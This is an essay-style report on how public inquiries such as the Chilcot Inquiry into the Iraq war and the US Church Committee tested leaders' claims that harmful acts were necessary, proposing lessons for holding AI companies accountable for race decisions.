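# Public inquiries into decisions justified by necessity, and what they offer for judging the AI race

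## What is a necessity claim, and why put one before a public inquiry?

A public inquiry is a temporary official investigation into a matter of public concern, and it publishes its findings. Some of the hardest cases for inquiries are those in which leaders did something dangerous or wrong and said they had no choice. On 18 March 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, asked the House of Commons to back an invasion of Iraq, arguing that years of diplomacy had failed to disarm Saddam Hussein and that backing down would leave a worse danger for later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

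Both men made a necessity claim, which defends a harmful or risky act on the grounds that no acceptable alternative existed. Amodei claims only that staying in the race is necessary, and leaves the speed open to debate. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had described the company's course as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. Both essays argue for a slower pace.

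Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Asked that same week whether the industry should slow down, President Trump answered that the country was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) in the same paper. Johnson's remark is a necessity claim, while Trump's reported answer is closer to a statement of what he wants, which does not by itself show that every alternative is unacceptable.

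A race decision is a decision to train, scale or release a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), or to relax a safeguard, that its makers justify by what rivals would otherwise do. The justification always contains a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had they decided differently. People outside the companies dispute that counterfactual. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, for instance, concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think. But the people who made the claim hold much of the evidence that would settle such a dispute, often under a security classification or a confidentiality agreement. This is the main practical reason for wanting an official body with access to the record.

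### Dirty hands

Philosophers discuss these cases as the problem of dirty hands. The idea goes back to Machiavelli and the name comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the present debate owes most to *Political Action*, an article by the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973). Walzer thought that a person can face a choice in which every available course is wrong, and that people who govern often do. In his view, an act of government may have consequences that make it exactly the right thing to do and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong.

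Walzer's starkest example is a politician who wins office on a promise to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the colonial capital, timed to explode within twenty-four hours, and the new leader must decide whether to authorise the torture of a captive who knows, or probably knows, where they are. He believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer holds that the leader has committed a moral crime, even if he had to order the torture, and that his willingness to acknowledge his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is fit for politics.

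Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, reply that an act cannot be both right and wrong. They think moral rules summarise past experience of what does good, so a leader who breaks one after careful calculation may have made a mistake but has committed no crime. Some of them allow that feelings of guilt are useful, because they stop people from breaking rules too readily. Walzer answers that a man who believed his guilt was merely useful would soon stop feeling it. This disagreement matters less to an inquiry than it seems to, because either way somebody has to establish whether the act really was the best one available. A philosopher inventing an example can stipulate most of what is disputed in a real case. Walzer concedes this near the end of the article, where he observes that politicians commit crimes that they "only think ought to be committed".

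He also draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between excuses, which typically admit a fault, and justifications, which deny one. The distinction helps in reading necessity claims. Hamlet offers both an excuse and a justification when he says "I must be cruel only to be kind", claiming with "must" that he has no choice and with "kind" that the result will be good. Amodei's pairing of "infeasible" with "undesirable" is similar. The claim that nobody could stop AI development needs different evidence from the claim that nobody should, and a leader who cannot prove one may fall back on the other without anyone noticing.

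Walzer compares three traditions on how a leader with dirty hands answers for what he did. Machiavelli names no penalty for his successful prince, Max Weber's tragic politician suffers inwardly and so sets his own penalty, and the assassins in a play by Albert Camus accept execution. Walzer prefers Camus, because imagining a punishment that fits the crime forces people to look closely at the crime. But he sees nobody, other than a priest hearing confession, who could be trusted to impose one. He discusses penalty and penance but not inquiries, so the idea that a leader who did wrong for a good reason still owes an account of it is an inference from his argument. The inference is a small step, because nobody can fit a penalty to an act, or decide that it deserves none, without first learning what the leader did and why.

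Walzer's argument needs more care when applied to companies, because he set politicians apart from other entrepreneurs as people who claim to act in everyone's name, rule over others and use violence. An AI executive commands no army, but one who says that "we" must not let authoritarian states build AI first is claiming to act for far more people than his shareholders, and he takes chances that could endanger them. Walzer's politicians also plead competition, saying they can hardly behave better because others "set the terms of the competition". That defence is weaker when the claimant helped to create the necessity than when rivals imposed it. Walzer points out that the people in his examples had in an important sense chosen to be where they were, and so had the founders of AI companies. Amodei himself grants that being ahead accelerates the field, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies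 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to set a good example also induces others to race.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

Amodei has explained himself in public, at length and more than once. Whether that amounts to accountability depends on the definition. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly, and usefully, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend his or her conduct, the forum may ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman may expose a failing, and parliament may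 then put pressure on the minister.

A published essay falls short of this standard, however candid it is, because its writer chose what to disclose and had no duty to answer questions. Bovens makes the same point about transparency in general, which informs a forum but does not replace it. He was writing about public bodies, mainly those of the European Union, and a private company owes fewer explanations. The definition still works as a checklist for assessing the places where a necessity claim might ordinarily be heard.

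Elections are the most obvious way to hold a government to account, though nobody elects the head of an AI company. Voters can impose a serious consequence by removing a leader, but they cast a single vote on years of policy and cannot cross-examine anyone or read classified papers. Bovens treats elections as the last link in a chain, dependent on the information that other forms of accountability bring out.

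Criminal courts have stronger powers of questioning. Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous type because judges apply detailed standards, but those standards also limit what judges examine. A prosecutor must name an offence and a defendant. A decision to go to war or to train a larger model may break no criminal law, and then no criminal court will ask whether it was necessary. In large organisations, a policy also passes through so many people and committees that outsiders struggle to say who did what, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. He also found that most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, though some made exceptions for local ones.

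An internal review avoids some of these obstacles, since insiders know where the papers are and who wrote them. However, the staff who conduct it often ultimately answer to the person who made the necessity claim. They can readily establish whether employees followed a procedure, but they are badly placed to find that the chief executive or the minister ignored an acceptable alternative.

The Hillsborough disaster, though no one defended it as a necessity, shows that an official proceeding can reach the wrong conclusion when important documents are kept secret. Ninety-seven Liverpool football supporters died in a crush at a Sheffield stadium in 1989, and the police blamed drunken and ticketless fans. As AP (2026) recounted, an inquest in 1991 found the deaths accidental. An independent inquiry examined the secret documents 21 years later, in 2012, and exposed wrongdoing by the police. In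 2016 the jury at a second inquest found that the victims had been unlawfully killed and that the fans' behaviour had played no part.

### Five questions to put to a necessity claim

There is no standard test for whether a necessity claim holds. The five questions below are a working framework for comparing cases, based on what such a claim must assert to succeed. No inquiry adopted them. Answering each one requires a different kind of record.

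1. **Was the threat real, and did the leader state it fairly?** The evidence is what the leader's own analysts believed, laid beside what the leader told the public at the time. For a government this means intelligence assessments and speeches; for an AI company, internal estimates of rivals' progress and public statements about them.
2. **Was action needed then?** Dated forecasts, deadlines and memoranda on the cost of waiting bear on this. A real threat may still have left months to spare.
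3. **Did the leader try the alternatives?** Options papers, minutes of meetings and correspondence with allies or rivals would show it. An empty file is informative too, if the organisation normally kept one.
4. **Could the act achieve its aim?** Plans, expert advice and recorded dissent from before the decision are the relevant papers.
5. **Did the leader foresee the harm and limit it?** Here the record consists of risk assessments, warnings from staff, and evidence of which safeguards the organisation paid for and kept.

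A bad answer on the threat, the timing, the alternatives or the aim weakens the necessity claim. If talks with a rival had a good chance of success and nobody tried them, the act was not necessary, however sincere the leader was. A bad answer on harm need not weaken the claim, because a necessary act can still be carried out carelessly. The question about harm also covers degree and excess, which Walzer says his account leaves out because he considers only crimes that ought to be committed.

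All five concern what the leader knew or could have found out when deciding. Walzer argues that outcomes have many causes and may owe a great deal to luck. He is objecting to a view he finds in Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a good outcome clears the leader afterwards. If an AI company's risky release did no damage, the company may have judged well or been lucky, and only papers from before the release can help to show which.

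### Four forms of inquiry

An inquiry's legal form strongly affects how much of that record it obtains. In a non-statutory inquiry, a minister appoints the members and writes the terms of reference, which set out what they must examine and therefore what they may leave out. The members have no legal power to compel anyone, so they rely on the government's cooperation. The Chilcot Inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, which began in 2009 and reported in 2016, took this form. Of the three main precedents, it is the closest to this report's subject because it examined a decision that a leader had defended as unavoidable.

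A statutory inquiry has the legal power to compel people to give evidence and hand over documents. In Britain, this power normally comes from the Inquiries Act 2005. None of the three precedents was a British statutory inquiry. These powers can matter enough for a government to add them partway through an inquiry. The inquiry into the Post Office's faulty Horizon computer system began without them in 2020 and gained them in 2021.

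Legislators can also investigate for themselves. In 1975 the US Senate created the Church Committee, chaired by Senator Frank Church, to examine the intelligence agencies, whose officials had often defended secret and sometimes illegal operations as necessary in the Cold War. It was a select committee, a group of legislators appointed for a particular task. Such a committee can issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable orders to testify or hand over documents, but its members belong to political parties and face elections.

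An independent commission draws its members from outside the sitting legislature, and its powers depend on the law or order that creates it. Congress set up the 9/11 Commission by law in 2002 and gave it the power of subpoena, so it was also statutory in the broad sense. It fits the subject least well of the three precedents because its main task was to explain a failure to act: why the US government had not prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of the five questions are hard to apply when no leader is defending a harmful act. The commission is useful here for how it used legal powers to get secret papers and senior officials' testimony from a reluctant White House.

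## How did the Chilcot Inquiry judge the case for war in Iraq?

Gordon Brown, Blair's successor as prime minister, announced an inquiry into the Iraq war in June 2009, more than six years after the invasion. Blair's government had resisted one. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) recounted in its executive summary that the House of Commons voted down three opposition motions in 2003 for an independent inquiry into the pre-war intelligence, and that Blair's resistance became untenable only when President Bush decided to set up his own inquiry. The British review that followed, under Lord Butler, dealt with intelligence, so nobody had yet examined the decision to invade as a whole.

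Brown appointed five people to the inquiry. Sir John Chilcot, the chairman, was a retired civil servant who had run the Northern Ireland Office. The other members were the historians Sir Lawrence Freedman and Sir Martin Gilbert; Sir Roderic Lyne, a former ambassador to Russia; and Baroness Prashar, a member of the House of Lords who had led several public bodies. All were Privy Counsellors, a status that lets people outside government see secret papers in confidence. None was a judge. Freedman had contributed ideas to a speech on military intervention that Blair gave in Chicago in 1999.

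According to *The Iraq Inquiry*, The National Archives' catalogue entry for the inquiry's records, the government did not consult the members on their terms of reference before appointing them. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, also nominated the inquiry's secretary, Margaret Aldred, who had worked on foreign and defence policy at the centre of government. Chilcot knew about her background and agreed. Both men wanted a senior official, ideally one who had dealt with Iraq, but this meant that an insider helped to run an investigation of her former colleagues.

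The inquiry had wide terms of reference, covering the approach to war, the war itself and the occupation, from the summer of 2001 to the end of July 2009, according to Access to Law's *Iraq Inquiry*. But the panel had none of the powers of a statutory inquiry. Witnesses did not testify under oath, although they signed transcripts to confirm that their evidence was truthful. The panel also could not rule on whether the war was lawful. In *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, delivered on the day the report was published, Chilcot (2016) said that only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could settle that.

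Even so, the government mostly cooperated. About 150 witnesses gave evidence. Blair appeared twice, in January 2010 and January 2011, and answered further questions in writing. The panel drew on about 150,000 government documents and spent roughly £10 million. Its report filled 12 volumes and, according to Foster (2016) in *Chilcot Iraq report*, ran to 2.6 million words.

### Free to read, but not to publish

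In the Cabinet Office's *Iraq Inquiry information sharing protocol* (2009), the government agreed to give the panel all the information it needed, and in return the panel agreed to protect anything secret. According to the journalist John Rentoul's *Chilcot inquiry* (2014), the panel could see any confidential paper it wanted, but it had to get the paper declassified, or officially cleared for release, before publishing it. The Cabinet Secretary could refuse if he thought publication would harm the public interest, on grounds of national security, defence or international relations, and his decision stood even if the panel disagreed.

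Late in 2010 the panel asked to publish extracts from Blair's notes to Bush and from records of their conversations. Chilcot told the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Gus O'Donnell, that a reliable account had to quote what Blair had said to the president, because when and how Blair had committed Britain to war was a central question. He added that secrecy was pointless, since Blair, Bush and two of Blair's closest aides had already described some of the exchanges in their memoirs. O'Donnell refused just before Christmas. The Independent's *Iraq inquiry cannot publish Blair-Bush exchanges* (2011) reported that he thought publication was likely to damage Britain's international relations, and that the Cabinet Office considered it particularly important to protect the channel between prime minister and president. Chilcot wrote twice more, but O'Donnell did not change his mind.

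The Independent's *Iraq* revealed that O'Donnell had consulted Blair before refusing, under a convention that covers the papers of earlier governments. Blair therefore had a chance to comment on what the public might read about his own conduct, while David Cameron, the prime minister of the day, had no part in the decision. O'Donnell was due to give evidence to the panel the following week.

The government had a serious argument for confidentiality, which a private citizen, Stephen Plowden, tested in 2010 by requesting the record of a telephone call between Blair and Bush on 12 March 2003. Rentoul describes nearly four years of appeals, during which Campbell, Blair's former communications chief, published his own account of the call, including Bush's half-joking threat against the Conservatives if they tried to bring Blair down. The Upper Tribunal still ruled against releasing the official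 record. It reasoned that a diary like Campbell's is informal and to some extent deniable, whereas a government that publishes an official record deliberately breaks another government's confidence. The Foreign Office had also argued that future presidents would speak less frankly if they expected early publication. This is a good reason to withhold what Bush said but a weaker one to withhold what Blair said, although the tribunal thought it wrong in principle to separate the two sides of the conversation.

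Chilcot's compromise in May 2014 did roughly that. He settled for "gists and quotes" from 25 notes and more than 130 records of conversations, and accepted that the panel's use of them should not reflect Bush's views. That July Sir Jeremy Heywood, who had succeeded O'Donnell, told MPs he was sorry it had taken so long. The panel eventually obtained more than the compromise had promised, and in July 2016 it published Blair's notes themselves, with redactions, alongside the report.

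### The note of 28 July 2002

In the most quoted of these notes, written almost eight months before the invasion, Blair assured Bush that he would be with him "whatever". Five years before publication, The Independent could report only that a memo from 2002 "is said to have" promised Britain's support. Once the note was published, readers could see what Blair had offered, on what terms and with whose agreement.

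According to Chilcot, Blair's note told Bush that things would have to change in three areas if the United States wanted a coalition: the Middle East peace process, authority from the United Nations, and public opinion in Britain, Europe and the Arab world. Blair wrote it without his colleagues' agreement, and the Iraq Inquiry found that he had not discussed the proposals with them. The Inquiry concluded that the note put Britain on a path from which it would be very difficult to withdraw, but accepted that the government could still have pulled out in March 2003, or that the Commons could have stopped it.

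Another line in the note bears more directly on whether war was necessary. Blair wrote that Saddam "could be contained", though he added that containment was always risky. On 18 March 2003 he told the Commons that the threat from Saddam's arsenal could not simply be contained. Several witnesses explained the government's harder line by saying that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed how ministers weighed risk. That change cannot explain the difference between Blair's two statements, because he wrote the note ten months after the attacks. Events between the note and the speech might explain some of the difference, including an Iraqi weapons declaration in December 2002 that left many old questions unanswered. The note shows that Blair had privately treated containment as a risky but available option, though it does not prove that he lied to Parliament.

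### Why it took seven years

The dispute over the notes delayed the later stages of the inquiry. British inquiries normally let people answer criticism before a report is published. This practice is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the 1970s complaining that government inspectors had condemned him without a proper chance to respond. To give people a fair chance, a panel has to show them both the criticism and the evidence for it, and Chilcot's panel could not settle its draft until it knew which documents it could use.

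The hearings ended in early 2011, but the panel did not write to the people it meant to criticise until late 2014. Chilcot set no public deadline for replies. Some replies created more work by raising new issues or pointing to papers the panel had not seen. Officials then had to check the whole text for risks to national security. In 2015, bereaved families threatened legal action over the delay. Gilbert fell ill in 2012 and died before the report came out.

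Maxwellisation thus explains only the later part of the delay, and the argument over declassification explains much of the rest. Because Maxwellisation let former ministers read and answer the criticism before publication, they had little ground to complain afterwards that they had not been heard. But by the time the report came out in July 2016, Blair had been out of office for nine years, and no one the panel criticised still had a ministerial career to lose over Iraq.

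### The threat and the timetable

Chilcot said that one of the panel's two questions was whether it had been "right and necessary" to invade Iraq in March 2003, so the inquiry explicitly tested a claim of necessity. The panel's findings answer all five questions set out earlier in this report.

The Iraq Inquiry distinguished what Blair believed about the threat from what the intelligence supported. Ministers and officials shared an ingrained belief that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological weapons and wanted more. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for the government, believed this too, and its chairman was still telling Blair on 17 March 2003 that Iraq had such weapons, so Blair had not made the threat up. But in the foreword to a government dossier published in September 2002, he wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq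 was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The inquiry found that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt. The committee had also judged that Iraq could not make a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective, and that it would need at least five years after they ended to produce enough fissile material for one. The panel noted that these conclusions rested on assessments from the time, not on hindsight.

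Blair's case depended heavily on the fear that terrorists would get hold of weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Inquiry thought this fear was reasonable in general, but found that the intelligence assessments gave no basis for saying Iraq posed that danger. The Joint Intelligence Committee had seen no credible evidence that Iraq had secretly passed weapons technology to terrorist groups. Iran, North Korea and Libya were of greater concern than Iraq for the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles.

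The inquiry put some of the blame on intelligence officials. It said that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have corrected Blair's use of "beyond doubt", and that neither the committee nor policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier. Hans Blix, who led the UN weapons inspectors, reported on 7 March 2003 that Iraq was taking more initiatives to cooperate, and the inquiry thought this should certainly have prompted a review. Robin Cook, who resigned from the cabinet on 17 March, had concluded from the same information as Blair that Iraq probably had no weapon it could deliver against a city. His speech matters to the judgement on Blair because it shows that a minister could doubt the case at the time.

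Chilcot concluded that there was no imminent threat in March 2003 and that containment could have been adapted and continued for some time, though he allowed that military action might have become necessary later. The Iraq Inquiry's *Conclusions* on pre-war strategy state that the US administration "entirely" drove the timing of military action. Blair had told the Commons in September 2002 that he could not say Saddam would use his weapons that year or the next. In January 2003 he wanted the inspectors to have until the end of March or early April, but then accepted an American timetable for action by mid-March.

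### The alternatives

The panel's best-known finding is that Britain joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options for disarmament, so military action at that time was not a last resort. Documents show that Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, told his American counterpart in December 2002 that their governments needed a "plan B" for postponing military action, on the basis that inspections and the threat of force were containing Saddam. By March 2003, Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and the inspectors were preparing to use surveillance flights and to interview Iraqis abroad. Blix thought his remaining tasks would take months.

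On 14 March, President Chirac of France told Blair that he was prepared to shorten a proposed 120-day timetable for inspections, and suggested that their foreign ministers look for flexibility. Blair replied that "every avenue must be explored". According to the Iraq Inquiry, he afterwards suggested to Bush that they would need to show that France would not authorise force in any circumstances. Chirac's offer might have come to nothing, because he still refused any ultimatum that led automatically to war. But the two conversations suggest that by then Blair was preparing to explain the failure of diplomacy. Three days later, only Britain, the United States and Spain argued in the UN Security Council that every option short of force had been exhausted.

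Blair could fairly object that containment was wearing out. He told the panel that sanctions were eroding and that the policy had been only partly successful, and there was evidence for this. In February 2001 the Joint Intelligence Committee estimated that Saddam would divert between $1.5 billion and $1.8 billion that year through smuggling and abuse of a UN programme. The inspections also depended on the threat of invasion. France, Germany and Russia themselves proposed in February 2003 to back reinforced inspections with a military build-up, much of which the United States would presumably have had to provide. Continued containment would have been expensive and might eventually have failed. But this objection does not refute the panel's counterfactual, which requires only that containment could have lasted for some time beyond March 2003.

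A harder objection is that Britain could not deliver this alternative, because the United States had decided to invade whatever Britain did. The Iraq Inquiry acknowledged that by mid-March Britain faced a "stark choice" between joining the invasion and staying out. Blair thought joining was necessary partly because of the alliance. He feared that Britain would lose vital cooperation if it stood aside, and he believed that he could influence American policy only from the inside. The panel agreed that the government was right to think very carefully about both points, but found that Blair had overestimated his influence. Chilcot said that the relationship with the United States had proved strong enough to bear honest disagreement. This part of the report comes closest to the reasoning behind a race decision. Although the United States was going to invade anyway, the panel treated staying out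 as a real option for Britain, and one whose damage to the alliance Blair had probably overestimated.

### The aim, the harm and the law

The government's declared aim was to disarm Iraq, but Iraq turned out to have dismantled its weapons programmes already. The government had also promised to help build a united and democratic country at peace with its neighbours. The Iraq Inquiry judged that by 2009 the outcome "fell far short of strategic success". The panel based its criticism on what the government knew at the start rather than on hindsight. The Ministry of Defence had described the post-war phase as "strategically decisive" in December 2002, yet when the invasion began three months later, the government was in no position to conclude that satisfactory plans existed. Ministers knew that the American plan had shortcomings but never formally considered making British participation conditional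 on a better one. However, the panel could not identify any approach that would have guaranteed greater success in the circumstances of March 2003.

Officials had foreseen much of the harm. In February 2003 the Joint Intelligence Committee warned that military action would heighten the threat from al-Qaida, and that chemical or biological material might reach terrorists if the regime collapsed. Blair told the panel that he had known of this assessment, and that it would have been completely wrong to back down because of the threat of terrorism. Baroness Manningham-Buller, who ran the Security Service from 2002 to 2007, testified that British involvement had radicalised "a few among a generation". Blair also argued that nobody could have known how badly things would go after the invasion. Chilcot answered that hindsight was not required, because there had been explicit warnings of internal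 strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaida activity. Officials and a senior general raised the need to prepare for the worst case, but the panel found no evidence that anyone took responsibility for doing so. By July 2009 at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, and more than 200 British citizens had died.

The panel could not rule on whether the war was lawful, so it described how the government concluded that it was. Security Council resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, had given Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. In January 2003 Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general and the government's chief legal adviser, gave Blair draft advice that this resolution did not by itself authorise force. By 27 February he thought that one could make a "reasonable case" that it revived an authorisation from 1990. He put this in writing on 7 March and warned that a court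 might well disagree. The armed forces and the civil service asked for a clear answer, and on 13 March he decided that the "better view" was that an invasion would be lawful.

That view held only if Iraq had missed its final opportunity, and Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that it had. Blair's office did so the next day in a letter that the Iraq Inquiry called perfunctory. Nobody made a formal record of the decision, and its precise grounds remain unclear. Goldsmith had earlier advised that the inspectors' views would be highly significant, yet the letters refer only to Blair's view. Blair, who was arguing for war, had therefore certified the fact on which its legality depended. The Inquiry thought that senior ministers should have considered the question on the basis of formal advice, and it called the circumstances of the whole decision "far from satisfactory".

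### Blair's reply

Blair responded within hours in the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), accepting full responsibility for the decision "without exception or excuse". He expressed sorrow for the dead, said that he had acted in good faith, and maintained that the report cleared him of lying and of making a secret commitment to war. He also told reporters that day that he would make the same decision again in the same position.

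Blair had a good case that he had not lied. The panel had expressly declined to question his belief in the threat, and Chilcot told a committee of MPs that November that he absolved Blair of deliberately trying to deceive Parliament or the public. But good faith does not answer the panel's main criticisms that Blair overstated what the intelligence showed and went to war while alternatives remained.

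Blair's explanation for the war had also changed. After inspectors failed to find stockpiles, he told the Commons in 2004 that Saddam had still had the intent and capability to make weapons. Chilcot pointed out that Blair had not given this explanation before the war. Blair's best remaining argument, from his memoirs, is that Britain would have had to deal with Saddam at some point. Nobody can disprove that, and Chilcot partly conceded it. But it only supports a war at some unknown date, and Blair had asked Parliament to approve one that week. In Walzer's terms, Blair took responsibility for the war and regretted the harm it caused, but did not accept that he had done wrong.

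### After the report

H-Diplo/ISSF's *Policy Roundtable 1-1 (2016) on the Chilcot Inquiry* (2016), a debate among scholars from that September, observed in its introduction that most people had concluded that the report confirmed what they already believed. Channel 4 News' *Chilcot Inquiry* found Chilcot's spoken statement starker than the full report, which may be why so many accounts quote it. The government did not dispute the findings. Hansard's *Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) records Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, telling the Commons on 13 July that a reading of the report suggested that "flaws, errors and omissions abounded".

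On 30 November 2016 the Scottish National Party used the newly published notes as the basis for a motion asking for a Commons committee to examine the contrast between what Blair had told Bush in private and what he had told Parliament and the public. MPs rejected the motion by 439 votes to 70. Most of the Labour and Conservative members who voted opposed it.

A former Iraqi general, Abdul Wahed al-Rabbat, tried to bring a private prosecution against Blair, Straw and Goldsmith for the crime of aggression, which means waging an unlawful war. A magistrates' court refused to issue a summons, and in July 2017 the High Court upheld the refusal because English law contains no such crime. The judges therefore did not rule on whether the war was legal, which Chilcot had said only a court could decide.

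In March 2017 the Commons committee on public administration and constitutional affairs published Parliament's own review, which focused more on the workings of government than on Blair. The committee doubted that existing safeguards would stop another prime minister from bypassing the cabinet, and supported a procedure that would let the Cabinet Secretary demand a written direction from one who did. It also criticised how long the inquiry had taken, and recommended that MPs debate and vote on any future inquiry's terms of reference, timetable and budget before it begins.

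## How did the Church Committee investigate secret agencies?

In 1954 a panel led by General James Doolittle advised President Eisenhower on the covert work of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Doolittle Report described an enemy that meant to dominate the world by any means. It said that in such a contest, hitherto "acceptable norms of human conduct do not apply", and that Americans would have to reconsider their ideas of fair play if the United States was to survive. The report claimed necessity for a whole way of working and named no particular act, so officials could apply the claim to almost anything.

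Senators quoted the passage 21 years later in the Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975). Doolittle's panel had not proposed killing anyone, but William Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, testified that its attitude was typical of the setting in which CIA officers had planned to kill foreign leaders. The committee also printed a 1960 message in which the head of the CIA's Africa division recommended an agent for use in the Congo. The official wrote that the man could tell right from wrong, but that if his case officer ordered a morally wrong act, he would regard it as necessary and therefore right. The act would be necessary because a superior had ordered it, rather than because the nation's survival depended on it.

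### The Senate's mandate

On 22 December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on American citizens for years, although the law barred it from domestic work. President Gerald Ford tried to contain the scandal by appointing his own commission. He then told newspaper editors that he wanted to keep investigators away from sensitive matters such as assassination plots (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2015, *White House Efforts to Blunt 1975 Church Committee Investigation into CIA Abuses*). The remark added to the pressure for an independent inquiry, and by the end of January 1975 both houses of Congress had set up investigations.

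The Senate voted by 82 to 4 on 27 January 1975 to create a select committee of six Democrats and five Republicans. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the resolution records that senators gave the committee the power of subpoena and told it to look for "illegal, improper, or unethical activities". The word "unethical" let the committee judge conduct that broke no law, which it needed to do because no American statute made it a crime to assassinate a foreign official abroad. The resolution also made necessity part of the committee's official task by directing it to study the "extent and necessity" of covert activities overseas.

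The Senate party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Hugh Scott, chose the committee's members to balance experience and political outlook. Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, had lobbied hard for the chair and got it after Philip Hart declined because of his health. John Tower, a Texas Republican, became vice-chairman. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the committee employed up to 150 staff, interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents. The Senate had allowed one year for the investigation but had to extend it to 16 months.

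### Getting at the files

The committee had the power of subpoena, but this did not guarantee it the files. When Church and Tower visited Ford in March 1975, he promised to cooperate but preferred not to put an agreement in writing, and proposed to go "case-by-case". A week later Church sent the CIA a list of the papers he wanted. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi have published the White House's marked-up copy, with handwritten notes by Richard Cheney, then a deputy assistant to the president. The White House initially refused eleven of the twenty special studies on the list, including the post-mortem on the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

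The CIA meanwhile sorted its records into four levels. Investigators would receive complete copies of the least sensitive papers and censored copies of the next group. They could read a third group, which officials called "fondling files", only at the agency that owned them. They would get only a briefing on the most sensitive papers. The CIA put memoranda to and from the president in this last group, so investigators would have the least access to the papers most likely to show what a president had known. Graded access is still a reasonable idea, and could suit AI companies' records too.

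The White House offered only abstracts of other records. Robert McFarlane, on the staff of the National Security Council (the president's forum for foreign and defence policy), reviewed 72 of the council's documents. He recommended that the committee see only a classified summary of many early ones on covert operations, so the committee would not have known what had been left out.

Officials also tried to control what people said. Colby released CIA employees from their secrecy oaths when they dealt with the committee, and in exchange Church agreed that his staff would sign secrecy agreements. In May the White House instructed Colby to describe covert operations only to Church and Tower, in general terms, and to submit his text beforehand to the president's lawyer, Philip Buchen. Buchen hoped the briefing would persuade the two senators to limit their investigation.

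The committee responded mostly by bargaining. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi describe it as appealing, cajoling and even begging, but its persistence worked. In March the White House ruled out access to Colby's report to Ford on the *New York Times* allegations, but in April Buchen recommended releasing it. The staff eventually obtained the "Family Jewels", the CIA's internal record of its own misdeeds, and used it to decide what else to request. Church also insisted that he had a right to publish any document he received. McFarlane wanted to withhold all classified material until this was settled, but the CIA's general counsel had just advised that the Constitution protected Congress, at least in part, from consequences for publishing secrets.

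To investigate the assassination plots, the committee took more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from over 75 witnesses and compared it with raw files from the agencies, the White House and three presidential libraries. An internal CIA study from 1967 gave it a useful lead. Richard Helms, the director who commissioned the study, had kept it but ordered its working papers destroyed. The Ford administration assured the committee that it had produced every relevant document, but the committee had no sure way to check.

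### What the committee found

The Church Committee concluded that American officials had started plots to kill two foreign leaders. From 1960 to 1965 the CIA tried to have Fidel Castro of Cuba murdered. It worked on poison cigars, exploding seashells and a contaminated diving suit, but none of them left the laboratory. It also hired American gangsters, who apparently got poison pills as far as Cuba. On 22 November 1963, the day President Kennedy was assassinated, a CIA officer delivered a poison pen to a Cuban who was willing to kill Castro. In 1960 the agency sent poison to the Congo to kill the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. Nobody administered it, and the committee found no evidence that the United States was involved when Congolese rivals killed him in 1961.

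Three other men died in plots by their own countrymen that American officials had encouraged or known about. Dissidents who had received American pistols and carbines shot Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, in 1961. The United States supported the generals who overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam in 1963, but the committee found that no American official had wanted him dead. In 1970 the CIA encouraged Chilean officers who planned to kidnap General René Schneider, the army's commander, because he opposed a coup. An American attaché gave one group submachine guns at two in the morning on 22 October. About six hours later, a different group fatally wounded Schneider while trying to abduct him.

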